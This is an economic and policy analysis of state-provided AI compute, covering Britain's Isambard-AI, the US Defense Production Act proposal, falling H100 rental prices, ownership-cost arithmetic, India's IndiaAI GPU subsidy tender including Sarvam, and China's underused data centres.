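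Chip supply may not have been the main cause of the delay. The university's timeline dates construction of the main site to mid-2024 and installation of the large system to early 2025. Bristol put the machine in prefabricated modules in a car park to save time, and the project took less than half the four to five years that the university considers normal. A government that starts from an empty site during a shortage needs chips, a building and a power connection, and being early in Nvidia's queue helps only with the chips.

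Until the large system arrived, those 168 chips were Britain's entire H100-class supply, enough for two start-ups wanting 64 chips each. Pilot users did not get access to them until late 2024. The government had also bought about 1,000 Intel accelerators for Dawn, a machine in Cambridge. In November 2023 it expected Dawn to be running within two months, but in April 2024 McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wrote that full service was still some months away.

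### What Britain asked of its users

In November 2023 the British government promised priority on its machines to its Frontier AI Taskforce, a team set up to study the dangers of advanced models. Under this approach, the government tests models on its own hardware instead of offering developers the hardware in exchange for a promise to test their own models. It still needs access to the models, which owning chips does not provide.

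Outside users now apply through several routes. One, called Gateway, is open to British companies of any size as well as universities and charities. It offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, equivalent to fewer than five chips running constantly. Under British subsidy law, UKRI (2025), the public research funder that manages the scheme, limits how much of a company's project the free computing can cover. For industrial research, the limit is 70% of eligible costs for a small company and 50% for a large one. For work closer to market, the limits are 45% and 25%. All projects must take place in Britain and aim to bring benefits there, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

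UKRI's application guidance does not require applicants to publish a model or submit it to safety tests, though successful applicants must also accept the terms in their offer letter. UKRI would find it hard to ask for much in return, because 10,000 GPU hours were worth $17,000 at the October 2025 contract price, and the staff time needed for a long application could use up a good part of that.

Larger grants of computing time came with a more commercial condition. In April 2026 six start-ups received access through Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund that offers up to 1 million GPU-hours per company. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* reports that the fund obtained a right of first refusal on future investment in several of them. This resembles the bargain that venture capitalists struck in 2023, but the company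 gives up less, since the state gets only the first chance to invest and must still pay for its shares. The other terms in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* require companies to do research and development in Britain, undergo background checks and comply with the law, including copyright law.

At the March 2026 contract price, a million GPU-hours were worth about $2.4 million if equivalent to rented ones. The fund could probably have asked for more, because within three months it had over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours (Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026)). Isambard-AI would produce 47.7 million hours a year if all its chips ran without a break. Applicants for free time have an incentive to request more than they need, but even half the hours requested would have taken up most of the machine's annual capacity.

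### How the holdings compared with a frontier cluster

In August 2023, Rosenvinge's *UK to spend GBP100 million on artificial intelligence chips* reported that the latest version of ChatGPT had been trained on as many as 25,000 Nvidia chips. Those chips would have been older than the H100, so the 22,000 H100s that the start-up Inflection announced in June 2023 are a better yardstick for the shortage.

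| State holding | Approximate H100 equivalents | When users gained access | Share of Inflection's 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pilot, all partners | 5,000 | from January 2024 | 23% |
| EU challenge, 8 million hours over a year | 460 | September 2024 (Tilde) | 2% |
| Isambard-AI, first batch | 168 | late 2024 | 0.8% |
| Isambard-AI, complete | 5,448 | August 2025 | 25% |

The American figure is an estimate from 2025 and may overstate what the pilot had in its first months. It also counts machines at many sites, which nobody could have used together for one training run. The EU hours were split between four companies.

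Isambard-AI looks stronger in the table than it was, because it opened two years after Inflection's announcement. In the world ranking of June 2025, reproduced in TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*, Britain's best machine achieved 216.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand million million calculations per second). That was well under half the 561.2 achieved by Eagle, which Microsoft had been running since the shortage and which was already on the list in November 2023. The ranking is only a rough guide, because it relies on more precise arithmetic than AI training needs.

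### The Defense Production Act proposal

The Defense Production Act of 1950 might have allowed an American president to get chips ahead of other buyers. It lets the president intervene in the economy to secure supplies for national defence, which Congress has defined to include protecting critical infrastructure. Dodge, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in September 2024, proposed using the Act to equip a public cloud that would first serve government users and later open to researchers.

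Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to fill defence-related orders before all others. Dodge reads the law as requiring two findings: that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Biden administration used this power during the 2022 baby formula shortage. Applied to GPUs, it would have required Nvidia to fill the government's orders before those of other customers.

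Title III lets the president buy an "industrial resource" or "critical technology item" for the government's own use or for resale. The president must normally find that the item is essential, that the market would not supply enough of it and that buying is the most practical remedy. Congress must approve any action above $50 million. The president can set aside these requirements in a national emergency or to prevent a shortfall that would severely damage national defence, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.

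The money would come from the Act's fund. Congress put $588 million into it for 2024, and its balance can't exceed $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation. At the server prices of August 2023, $50 million would have bought about 900 to 1,300 H100s, and $750 million about 13,000 to 20,000. The larger purchase would have come close to the size of Inflection's cluster, which none of the three programmes did. But it would have emptied a fund that also pays for other defence supplies, and the government would still have needed money for a building, a network and electricity.

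Dodge acknowledges that government orders could displace important private uses. A priority order could not have relieved the bottleneck in packaging and memory, so each chip for the state would have meant one fewer for somebody else. This would have increased the government's leverage by giving it chips to offer and by making the developers it had pushed back wait longer. If Nvidia had postponed start-ups' orders to fill the government's, the policy would also have hurt companies it was meant to help.

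Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the government legal priority over other chip buyers. Suppliers such as Nvidia must comply whether or not they want anything from the state, but this priority puts no obligation on developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. To influence developers with compute, the government must first receive the chips and install them, and the shortage may have ended by then.

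The government can also impose legal duties on developers. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require companies training the most powerful models to report on that training and on the results of their safety tests. He offered them no computing time in exchange. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Duties imposed this way are less durable than a state-owned cluster because a new president can revoke them.

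Dodge's plan also depends on Congress renewing the Act's main powers, which, as Dodge described the law, ran only to 30 September 2025. A president who wanted to use them for GPUs in 2026 would need a later extension. On Dodge's reading, the president would also need a real shortage, because both titles normally require a finding that the market cannot supply enough.

### Governments in the same queue

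Most governments were customers in 2023, so the shortage gave them little leverage. Nvidia also had Microsoft and Meta as customers, so it depended less on Britain than Britain did on its chips. Interviewees told Davies and Vipra that governments weaken their bargaining position when they insist on AI-specific hardware, because so few companies sell it. Large public orders can also push up the price for everyone.

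The shortage did help Britain by making ministers willing to spend. The budget tripled in eight months, and the machine grew from a proposed 3,000 GPUs to 5,448. But capacity bought during a shortage arrives later, when the market may have changed. For £225 million, Britain could in principle have rented about 5,200 H100s for two years at the contract price of late 2023. It would have owned nothing at the end and might not have found a provider with that many available, but it could have used any chips it did rent while developers were still struggling to get them.

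The EU was in a better position because it had ordered LUMI and Leonardo long before ChatGPT was released. It could offer 8 million hours of computing time without needing more chips from Nvidia, and it was the only one of the three governments to get companies to promise open release or publication during the shortage. The machines were older and slower than developers wanted, but the offer still drew 94 proposals.

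Timing also affected the value of Britain's purchase. At the contract price of late 2023, when Bristol ordered Isambard-AI, a full year of the machine's GPU hours would have been worth about $142 million. By October 2025, two months after regular users arrived, the same hours were worth $81 million.

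## Why rental prices fell from 2024 to October 2025

Rental prices fell for about a year and a half from spring 2024, which cut the value of Isambard-AI's hours. The table shows the fall using SemiAnalysis's price history. The last column again gives the value of a year's free use of a thousand accelerators, priced at the midpoint of the one-year contract range.

| Period | Composite index, $ per GPU-hour | On demand, $ per GPU-hour | One-year contract, $ per GPU-hour | Value of 8.76 million free hours |
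|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 5.78 | none | 2.50–3.10 | $24.5 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 | $20.6 million |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4.44 | 3.45 | 2.15–2.45 | $20.1 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 | $17.5 million |
| First quarter of 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 | $17.1 million |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 | $17.1 million |
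| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 | $16.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.90 | 2.00–3.00 | 1.50–2.00 | $15.3 million |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 | $14.9 million |

The contract price fell by $1.10 in all, 80 cents of it by the end of 2024. It then barely moved for six months before falling again in the summer.

The size of the fall depends on the series. The composite fell by 51%, the one-year contract price by 39% and the on-demand price, for which data start a quarter later, by about a third. The composite fell further than the contract price partly because it gives more weight to hyperscalers, which started from much higher prices. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports a drop of 64%, from $8 to $2.85, but also cites an index from the data firm Silicon Data that fell by only 23% between September 2024 and June 2025. Crosley dates the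 $8 price to late 2024, when SemiAnalysis's composite was already below $4. Cheah dates it to 2023, and probably only desperate buyers paid it.

### More chips and more sellers

The best-supported explanation is growth in the supply of H100s. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, attribute the fall during 2024 to rising H100 production. The timing fits this explanation, since TSMC had been adding packaging capacity since mid-2023 and the contract price fell most steeply, by 16% in a quarter, in spring 2024, when delivery times were shrinking fast. Chips that buyers had ordered in the panic of 2023 were also arriving, some at least six months late.

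Many of those chips went to new cloud companies, known as neoclouds. By March 2025 Patel and colleagues counted more than 100 providers competing for mostly the same customers. A hundred small sellers with loans to repay are under more pressure to compete on price than three or four hyperscalers are, even though neoclouds don't add to the supply of chips, since Nvidia could have sold the same H100s to Microsoft. According to SemiAnalysis, until late 2025 operators cared most about keeping their machines busy before the next generation of chips arrived.

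The number of providers overstates the competition, though. Many were not ready for customers, and some lacked even basic security certifications. Large companies therefore mostly stayed with the hyperscalers and CoreWeave and kept paying more. Start-ups that could tolerate an inexperienced supplier got the lower prices.

### Resold time and open-weight models

Some of the new supply came from customers reselling capacity they had rented. Companies that signed three- to five-year contracts in 2023 often finished training their first model with years left on the contract. They had already committed the money, so any rent they collected reduced their loss. According to Cheah, the typical reseller had 64 to 512 accelerators and would rather undercut the main providers than risk finding no tenant. By August 2024, a buyer willing to bid for a rental of a few days or weeks could get an H100 for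 $1 to $2 an hour.

Cheah linked these resales to the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download. After Meta released Llama 3, a company that wanted its own model could adjust an existing one (fine-tuning) instead of training from scratch. Fine-tuning usually takes one eight-GPU server and rarely more than four servers, while training even a small language model takes at least 16. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide still needed 16 or more servers for training, and that there were more than 50 H100 clusters of that size.

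Those counts are estimates by one person, Cheah, who had an interest in the subject as co-founder of a company that runs open models for customers. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours were resold. Resale explains the very low prices for short rentals better than the fall in one-year contract prices, because few buyers would rely on another customer's unused hours for a year's work.

Open-weight models also created demand, since every company that downloads one needs accelerators to run it. Patel and colleagues noted that H200 rental prices steadied, and even rose for a while, when DeepSeek released its model in early 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, the use of open models was helping to keep H100s busy by late 2025. So open models probably lowered rental prices in 2024, when they replaced training runs, and supported prices a year later, when many more people were using them.

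### Newer chips and Amazon's price cut

Nvidia announced its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB200, while the H100 was still its main product. Newer chips lower the rent of older ones because customers pay for work done, and an older chip does less per hour. Patel and colleagues calculated that if a GB200 rents for $2.20 an hour, an H100 must rent for $0.98 to be equally good value, which implies that the GB200 does about 2.2 times as much work per hour.

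The effect began before Blackwell chips were common. Buyers in late 2024 were planning for them and hesitated to make multi-year commitments to H100s. Nvidia's Jensen Huang encouraged that hesitation in March 2025 by saying that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away" (Hopper is the H100's generation). He was wrong, and the one-year price never came near $0.98, presumably because there weren't enough Blackwell chips for most H100 customers to switch.

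SemiAnalysis's April 2024 forecast came within 2–3% of actual H100 prices over the following year. This supports its general account of why prices fell, but the forecast combined the number of chips in use with the cost of newer ones, so we can't tell from its accuracy which mattered more.

Amazon's price cut mostly followed the market. AWS lowered the on-demand price of H100s by 44% and of H200s by 25% from 1 June 2025 (*Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*, 2025). By then, the one-year contract price had already fallen 30% since early 2024.

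The cut helps explain the composite's sudden drop, from an average of $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July. The midpoint of the contract price fell by only 10 cents over the same period. A start-up negotiating a one-year contract saved about 5%, but a government watching the composite would have thought its compute had lost a sixth of its value in a few weeks.

In the same announcement, AWS described GPUs as scarce, with demand growing faster than supply. Companies like to present price cuts as generous, so this isn't strong evidence of a shortage. But AWS was describing GPUs in general, and by then older and newer chips were in quite different markets.

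### The cost of owning an H100

A rental business has to recover what it paid for each chip during the hours when somebody is renting it. Leaving out interest and profit, its cost per rented hour is

(P / 8,760L + r) / u

where P is the cost of buying and setting up the accelerator, L its useful life in years, r the running cost per hour and u the share of hours in which it is rented.

Cheah put P at $50,000 or more for an H100 in a data centre, including upkeep but not electricity or cooling. The servers had become cheaper since the shortage. In October 2024 Patel and Nishball priced a server with eight H100s at $270,000, or $256,400 after removing memory and networking parts that most customers would never use. That is $32,000 to $34,000 per GPU, excluding the cluster's network, compared with at least $37,500 in August 2023.

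Electricity is a small part of the cost. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, according to Morph's *NVIDIA H100 Price and Specs (November 2026)* (2026). If the rest of the server and the cooling double that, and a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents, the electricity costs 14 cents an hour.

Over a five-year life, a chip's full cost is then $1.28 an hour if it is always rented and $1.83 if it is rented 70% of the time. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70, an owner needed to rent out each chip 75% of the time to break even. Interest at 10% on a loan repaid evenly over five years would raise that to 92%, as would a useful life of four years instead of five. Very few rental companies could count on renting out their chips that much of the time.

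The useful life is the most disputed number. Some cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over six years, and SemiAnalysis recalls financial analysts criticising them for it. An H100's useful life usually ends when its rent no longer covers the cost of running it, so it depends on future rental prices, which nobody knew. If analysts expected rents to keep falling quickly, they were right to call six years too long.

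Owners who were losing money on their GPUs still had good reason to keep renting them out. An idle H100 loses its owner about $1.14 an hour, which is its purchase price spread over five years. Renting it out for 50 cents an hour would bring in 36 cents after electricity and cut the loss to 78 cents. Rents could therefore stay below full cost for years without owners switching their machines off. Rents that low would stop people from buying more H100s, but they would not reduce the number already installed.

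*When we pay for AI cloud compute, what are we really paying* notes that an eight-GPU B200 server can cost over $500,000 and rent at a list price of more than $100 an hour, which would recover the purchase price in little more than six months if the server were never idle. By contrast, recovering $50,000 on an H100 at $1.70 an hour takes three years and four months of unbroken renting, before electricity costs.

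The fall in rental prices changes how a government should get computing time. *Who Pays for Thinking?* put the full cost of owning and housing an accelerator at about $2.40 per busy hour. In October 2025, a ministry could have rented H100s on a one-year contract for roughly 70 cents an hour less than that, and the private owner would have borne the loss.

### Whether a bubble had burst

In October 2024, Cheah made the best-known case that the market had collapsed. Nvidia had encouraged data-centre owners to expect $4 an hour over four years, but less than 18 months later H100s were being offered at $2. Cheah calculated that a new H100 needed a starting price of $2.85 an hour to match the return on the stock market, and would lose money if it started below $1.65. These figures assumed that rents would halve over the chip's five-year life and that it would always be rented out. Cheah advised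 renting H100s rather than buying them.

This was good advice for the next twelve months. On-demand prices stayed mostly between Cheah's two thresholds, so anyone who bought an H100 to rent out by the hour probably earned less than they would have in the stock market. The lower end of the one-year contract range dipped below $1.65.

Prices fell more slowly than the 40% a year or more that Cheah predicted, especially for small clusters. Between the last quarter of 2024 and October 2025, the one-year price fell by 15% and the composite by 27%. Latent Space, the newsletter that had published Cheah's argument, later judged it "true for the time" in *H100 prices are melting UP* (2026), but H100 prices had been rising strongly since December 2025. Customers rented the spare H100s of 2025 within months, whereas a burst bubble usually leaves behind assets that few people want.

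### Cheap servers and scarce clusters

Cheah expected prices to split by cluster size, with large clusters still renting for $2.90 an hour or more because the customers who needed them had no alternative. The provider Voltage Park was already charging more for H100s on InfiniBand, a fast network that lets many servers train one model together, than for those on ordinary Ethernet, which is fine for running a finished model.

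Large clusters are hard to build and harder to keep running. Patel and Nishball found that most new neocloud clusters in 2024 had 2,048 GPUs or fewer, and that even a top operator could expect a failure about once a week in a cluster of 512 H100s. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster 20 times as large would have a failure about every eight hours. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues thought CoreWeave was the only company outside the hyperscalers with experience running more than 10,000 H100s reliably.

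Well-known providers could also have slow networks. Most of the H100s Google rented out at that time had half the network bandwidth of its main competitors'. Patel and colleagues measured a 10% loss of efficiency in training one kind of large model and 15–20% in another. This loss effectively raised the price for customers training across hundreds of servers, but didn't matter to those renting a single server.

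The newest chips were even harder to get in bulk. In October 2024, Nvidia said Blackwell was sold out for a year. When Amazon launched its B200 servers in May 2025, customers could only book them in advance for fixed periods. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave later had to cut its planned capital spending for 2025 from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion after an outside developer fell behind on a data centre. The customer waiting for that capacity accepted later delivery and extended the contract, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value. The contract may have given the customer little choice, but a customer with a good alternative would have had reason to try to get out of it.

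Tunguz (2026) found that the spot-price premium for a Blackwell B200 over an H200 collapsed in late 2025. A developer could then rent a few of the newest chips for little more than the older ones, but renting thousands on one network, ready on a given date, required a long contract and a completed data centre.

### What state compute was worth in October 2025

For a start-up that wants 64 H100s for a year, Q is 560,640 hours. If the state charges nothing, C was about $950,000 in October 2025, compared with $1.67 million at the contract price of late 2023. The real difference was larger because the cost of waiting, W, was close to zero by 2025, when a start-up could choose among dozens of providers. A start-up might have accepted a million-dollar outside audit as a condition in 2023, but two years later the audit would have cost more than the offer was worth.

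A state that tried to recover its costs could offer only even smaller savings. Isambard-AI's full cost is roughly $1.30 to $1.55 per chip-hour at the 2023 exchange rate. If Britain had charged that much for chip-hours equivalent to rented H100 hours, the start-up would have saved between $85,000 and $225,000 over the year.

Many start-ups no longer wanted 64 chips. A start-up that fine-tuned an open model on a single server for a month would have paid about $15,000 at mid-range on-demand prices. Open-weight models had reduced Q as well as m, and a government could hardly ask for more than a short report in return for $15,000 of compute. The six-hour sessions that Eric Jonas could not get in 2023 would have cost about $1,000 each.

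For a frontier developer, even the $14.9 million in the table overstates the value of a thousand free H100s. Such a company was signing contracts for Blackwell chips, so the fair comparison is with the number of those that would do the same work. With Patel and colleagues' figures, m is then $0.98 and C is $8.6 million. The work would take about 450 GB200s, less than 2% of the roughly 24,000 chips in the smallest deals the biggest labs usually sign.

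W could still be large for these companies, because big clusters were running late. A three-month delay to 24,000 chips postpones $116 million of computing at $2.20 per chip-hour. But a thousand H100s in a university data centre would not have shortened that delay, since the developer could not connect them to its own cluster. A government would have needed tens of thousands of new chips on one fast network to help. Britain's Isambard-AI had 5,448 chips of the older generation.

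## Subsidised and idle state compute in India and China

India and China both expanded state-backed compute while rental prices were falling elsewhere. The Indian government rented accelerators from private companies and paid part of each user's bill. In China, local governments, state-backed firms and private investors built data centres. Both countries ended up with far more accelerators than developers were using.

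### India's tender

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.25 billion. The mission aimed to give start-ups, researchers and public bodies access to 10,000 accelerators without the state buying them. In August 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited cloud companies to quote hourly prices for each type of chip. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), the lowest bidder for a chip joined the programme first, and others could join only by matching its price. The government would pay up to 40% of an eligible user's bill.

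Ten companies qualified for India's programme, offering 18,693 accelerators. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) counts 12,896 H100s among them. According to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), 14,461 of the accelerators were already installed. At first, therefore, the programme mainly made existing private machines cheaper to use. A second round brought the total to 34,333, according to MeitY's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), and by mid-2026 it was above 38,000.

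Bids in the first round averaged ₹115.85 per GPU-hour. After the subsidy, users paid about ₹65 (75 US cents) on average, according to a July 2025 government statement in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). That average includes chips much weaker than the H100, which cost ₹92 an hour, 40% less than the second round's lowest H100 bid of ₹153.

### How large the discount was

MeitY compared the bids with "published market prices", which were far above what most customers outside India were paying. The table compares the first-round H100 bids with MeitY's market prices and SemiAnalysis's prices for the same quarter, converted at 86.5 rupees to the dollar.

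| H100 price, early 2025 | On demand, $ per GPU-hour | Twelve-month commitment, $ per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| MeitY's market price | 5.55 | 4.08 |
| SemiAnalysis, midpoint of range | 2.85 | 1.95 |
| Lowest Indian bid | 1.97 | 1.50 |
| User's price after a 40% subsidy | 1.18 | 0.90 |

On MeitY's figures, the tender alone cut the twelve-month price by 63%, but measured against SemiAnalysis's price, the cut was 23%. MeitY's benchmark for an eight-chip H100 server was ₹11,208 an hour, or ₹1,401 per chip, almost three times its own market price for a single H100.

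The saving was still substantial. For a start-up renting 64 H100s for a year, C was about $590,000 in early 2025, with $340,000 coming from the subsidy and the rest from the low bid. By October 2025, the market price had fallen to $1.70 and C to about $460,000. The start-up also had to pay roughly $500,000 of the bill itself, so the offer was of little use to a company without that money.

Some of the bids look too low to sustain. The previous section estimated the full ownership cost of an H100 at $1.28 per hour before interest, so a provider charging $1.50 had to keep it rented 85% of the time to cover that cost. The lowest twelve-month bid for the newer H200 was ₹100 ($1.16) per hour, which would not have covered the cost of even an H100 rented all the time. Any other provider offering H200s on those terms had to match that price.

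### What Sarvam received

The largest subsidy went to Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up. MeitY chose it in April 2025 to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for Indian languages and public services. According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*, Sarvam received ₹98.68 crore towards the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. An August 2026 essay on veda.ng, relying on Indian press reports, gives the total bill as ₹246.71 crore. On these figures, the state paid 40%, or about $11.5 million, and left Sarvam to pay the other $17.3 million.

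Those chips would supply 17.9 million GPU-hours, worth $35 million at the one-year contract price of spring 2025. C was therefore about $18 million, which is more than the subsidy because the tender price was also below the market price. C may have been higher, since few providers had 4,096 H100s on one fast network, even when single servers were cheap to rent.

Other developers may have received a larger subsidy than Sarvam's 40%. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* relays a report that the government would pay all the computing costs of training foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. The policy may have changed after Sarvam's award, which would explain the difference.

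### What Sarvam gave in return

The Indian government had said from the beginning that it might want shares in AI model makers. Its call for proposals, quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*, first offered grants or computing credits tied to milestones. Equity-based funding would follow, according to IndiaAI's *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models*.

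Sarvam issued convertible debentures to the state, a form of debt that in this case must convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported in June 2026 that they were expected to convert into 1–2% of the company during a funding round that valued it at $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. At the round's valuation, $11.5 million would have bought less than 0.8%, so the state seems to have got its shares at a discount, as early investors usually do.

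If the conversion goes ahead, the subsidy will have been closer to an investment than a gift. Sarvam might well have sold those shares to another investor for cash, as start-ups often do, so the equity is weak evidence that the state won an unusual concession by offering compute. Taking equity also used up leverage, because a company that has already given shares worth roughly as much as its computing discount has less reason to accept costly testing or openness as well.

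The other terms left Sarvam with most of the commercial value of its work. The developer must be an Indian entity but keeps the intellectual property, according to Outlook Business' *AI models seeking govt funding must address sector specific problems*. It can sell the model, while the government keeps "full autonomy to use it for public good", according to an official quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. MeitY also required developers to train on Indian data, which was little burden for a company selling Indian-language AI.

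Openness may have been a bigger concession for Sarvam, but it is unclear how firmly the state insisted on it. MeitY called the planned model open source in May 2025, but Outlook Business attributes the decision to release Sarvam's models under permissive licences partly to public pressure from people such as the entrepreneur Paras Chopra. If the grant had clearly required an open release, critics would have had little reason to demand one. MeitY described a model by another start-up, Soket, as open source, but did not use the term for the speech models it had chosen Gnani and Gan to build.

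Sarvam did deliver models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. NVIDIA describes them as open and says that Sarvam trained on more than 4,096 H100s. The release let Indian developers use the models without paying Sarvam, and it is the best candidate for a public benefit from the subsidy. But Sarvam might have released them openly anyway, because open release can also attract customers, as it may have done for Tilde in Europe.

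MeitY didn't use the tender to obtain safety testing. It announced an AI Safety Institute on the same day as its call for models, but didn't mention testing by the institute in its published criteria, which included compliance with data-protection and technology law and a strategy for reducing bias. The Mission budgeted about 0.2% of its total for safe and trusted AI, going by the figures in the veda.ng essay.

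Sarvam would face any new demand from a stronger financial position. Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026) reports that the company had raised $346 million that year by late October, about 12 times the full cost of its six months on the 4,096 chips. In November, *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, discussed criticism of Sarvam's plan to run open-weight models, several of them Chinese, for customers. Critics asked whether a company should build such a business after getting preferential access to GPUs. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think Sarvam should answer for the technology it was expected to develop, but they put more of the blame on a policy that picks companies without building an industry around them.

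### Smaller users

Most users received far less than Sarvam. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives a total of 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for the 237 projects. Sarvam's allocation was nearly twice that, so the total evidently excludes the developers of foundation models. The average project got about 39,000 hours, enough to run four or five chips for a year. At the average tender price, the state's 40% share of the cost comes to roughly $20,000 per project.

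The government did not require these users to share models or datasets, according to *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre. The paper proposes giving them vouchers for any compliant cloud provider and requiring open release in return. A university group would probably accept that condition for $20,000, but a company whose product depended on a private model probably would not.

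Much of this work might have gone ahead without a subsidy. Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* that computing power gets cheaper every year without government help, so India should spend more on data for its many languages. Computing power has become cheaper over the long run, but when Sahdev was writing in August 2026, H100s cost more to rent than they had a year earlier. A research group without a dollar budget also can't wait for prices to fall. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that the subsidised rate gave researchers a workable alternative to foreign clouds.

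### Assigned chips and working chips

Most of the accelerators committed to the IndiaAI programme were not being used for it. The veda.ng essay cites an Economic Times report of a letter from IndiaAI to its providers. Providers had committed 33,099 accelerators, of which IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 (38%) to users, who were using 7,418 (22% of the total). telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also reported in March that users were running only a fifth of the accelerators.

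The Takshashila Institution gave a higher figure in February, with 15,114 of about 40,000 chips "in use". That is also 38%, so it probably counts assigned chips. The other chips were not necessarily all idle, because the providers had their own customers and could rent chips outside the programme.

telecomlive blames slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. IndiaAI approved requests below 5,000 GPU-hours automatically once a month, but sent larger ones to a committee. An eight-chip server uses 5,000 hours in 26 days, so even a modest training project could need the committee's approval. In a falling market, a start-up with some cash could rent elsewhere the same afternoon.

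Some of the hours were also hard to use. A consultant, Abhijeet Kate, told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases put fine-tuning runs at risk, and that more than 60% of start-ups requesting access wanted GPUs for inference (running finished models). Such a company may promise its customers a fixed price for a year, so it needs a GPU supply that lasts a year. Subbarao said that many of the chips were better suited to inference than to training frontier models, and that the state's older AIRAWAT supercomputer had suffered outages.

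Providers bore most of the cost of unused chips and the government lost little money on them, because it paid its share only for services that approved projects used, according to an Upstox report on the tender. By 9 February 2026, IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore, less than 4% of the Mission's budget. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut the Mission's 2025–26 allocation from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore.

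### India's new terms in 2026

Providers in the fourth bidding round complained that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. One bidder, Yotta, had proposed 17,000 Nvidia B300 GPUs.

The government responded by taking on more of the risk. Officials told Business Standard in October 2026 that it would buy five years of computing time on 10,000 new accelerators and pass the hours to users as they applied. At ₹115 an hour, roughly the average price in earlier rounds, that would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half the Mission's original budget. This works out to ₹1,000 crore a year, as much as the Mission received for all of 2026–27. The government would recover some of the money only if users applied for the hours.

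A five-year purchase would give the state a firm claim on machines, which it had lacked. Its earlier agreements fixed a price but did not guarantee providers any customers. The same officials said providers would probably be free to sell computing time worldwide at commercial rates, because there was "not enough uptake" in India.

By then accelerators were scarce worldwide again. Completed H100 rentals at neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the lowest Indian bid, about ₹140, was worth $1.60 at most. A provider with a foreign customer could therefore earn at least a dollar more per hour outside the programme. Most of the gain from renting out India's spare chips would go to their private owners.

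### China's empty data centres

China's local governments took more of the risk from the start. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* lists local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators as the main builders of AI data centres. They announced more than 500 in 2023 and 2024. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* says that at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024 and that Beijing had encouraged local officials to speed up construction.

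MIT Technology Review (2025) reported that up to 80% of China's new computing capacity was idle by early 2025. Its reporter, Caiwei Chen, took the figure from Chinese news outlets, as AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) makes clear. The many other articles that give the figure all take it from MIT Technology Review, so it is a single estimate, and it is an upper limit. Demand for AI computing has grown a great deal since then, so the figure can't be used to judge how much of China's capacity is idle in late 2026.

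Even a much lower figure would have been ruinous. On the ownership figures used earlier, a centre that rents out its H100s 20% of the time has to earn about $6 per rented hour to recover their cost. In spring 2025, H100s outside China rented for less than $2 an hour on a one-year contract, and China's own rental market had collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*.

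Many builders knew little about computing. MIT Technology Review interviewed Xiao Li, a property contractor who began managing data-centre projects in 2023. Some investors did not need customers. According to *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, companies used AI projects to obtain land or subsidised green electricity, and some sold the electricity back to the grid at a profit. Others collected loans and tax breaks and left the buildings unused.

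China's local governments had in effect subsidised the construction of data centres, whether or not developers ran models in them. India's rule of paying only for hours used would have prevented much of this. But China's programme added data centres that might not otherwise have been built, while India's first round mostly used existing machines.

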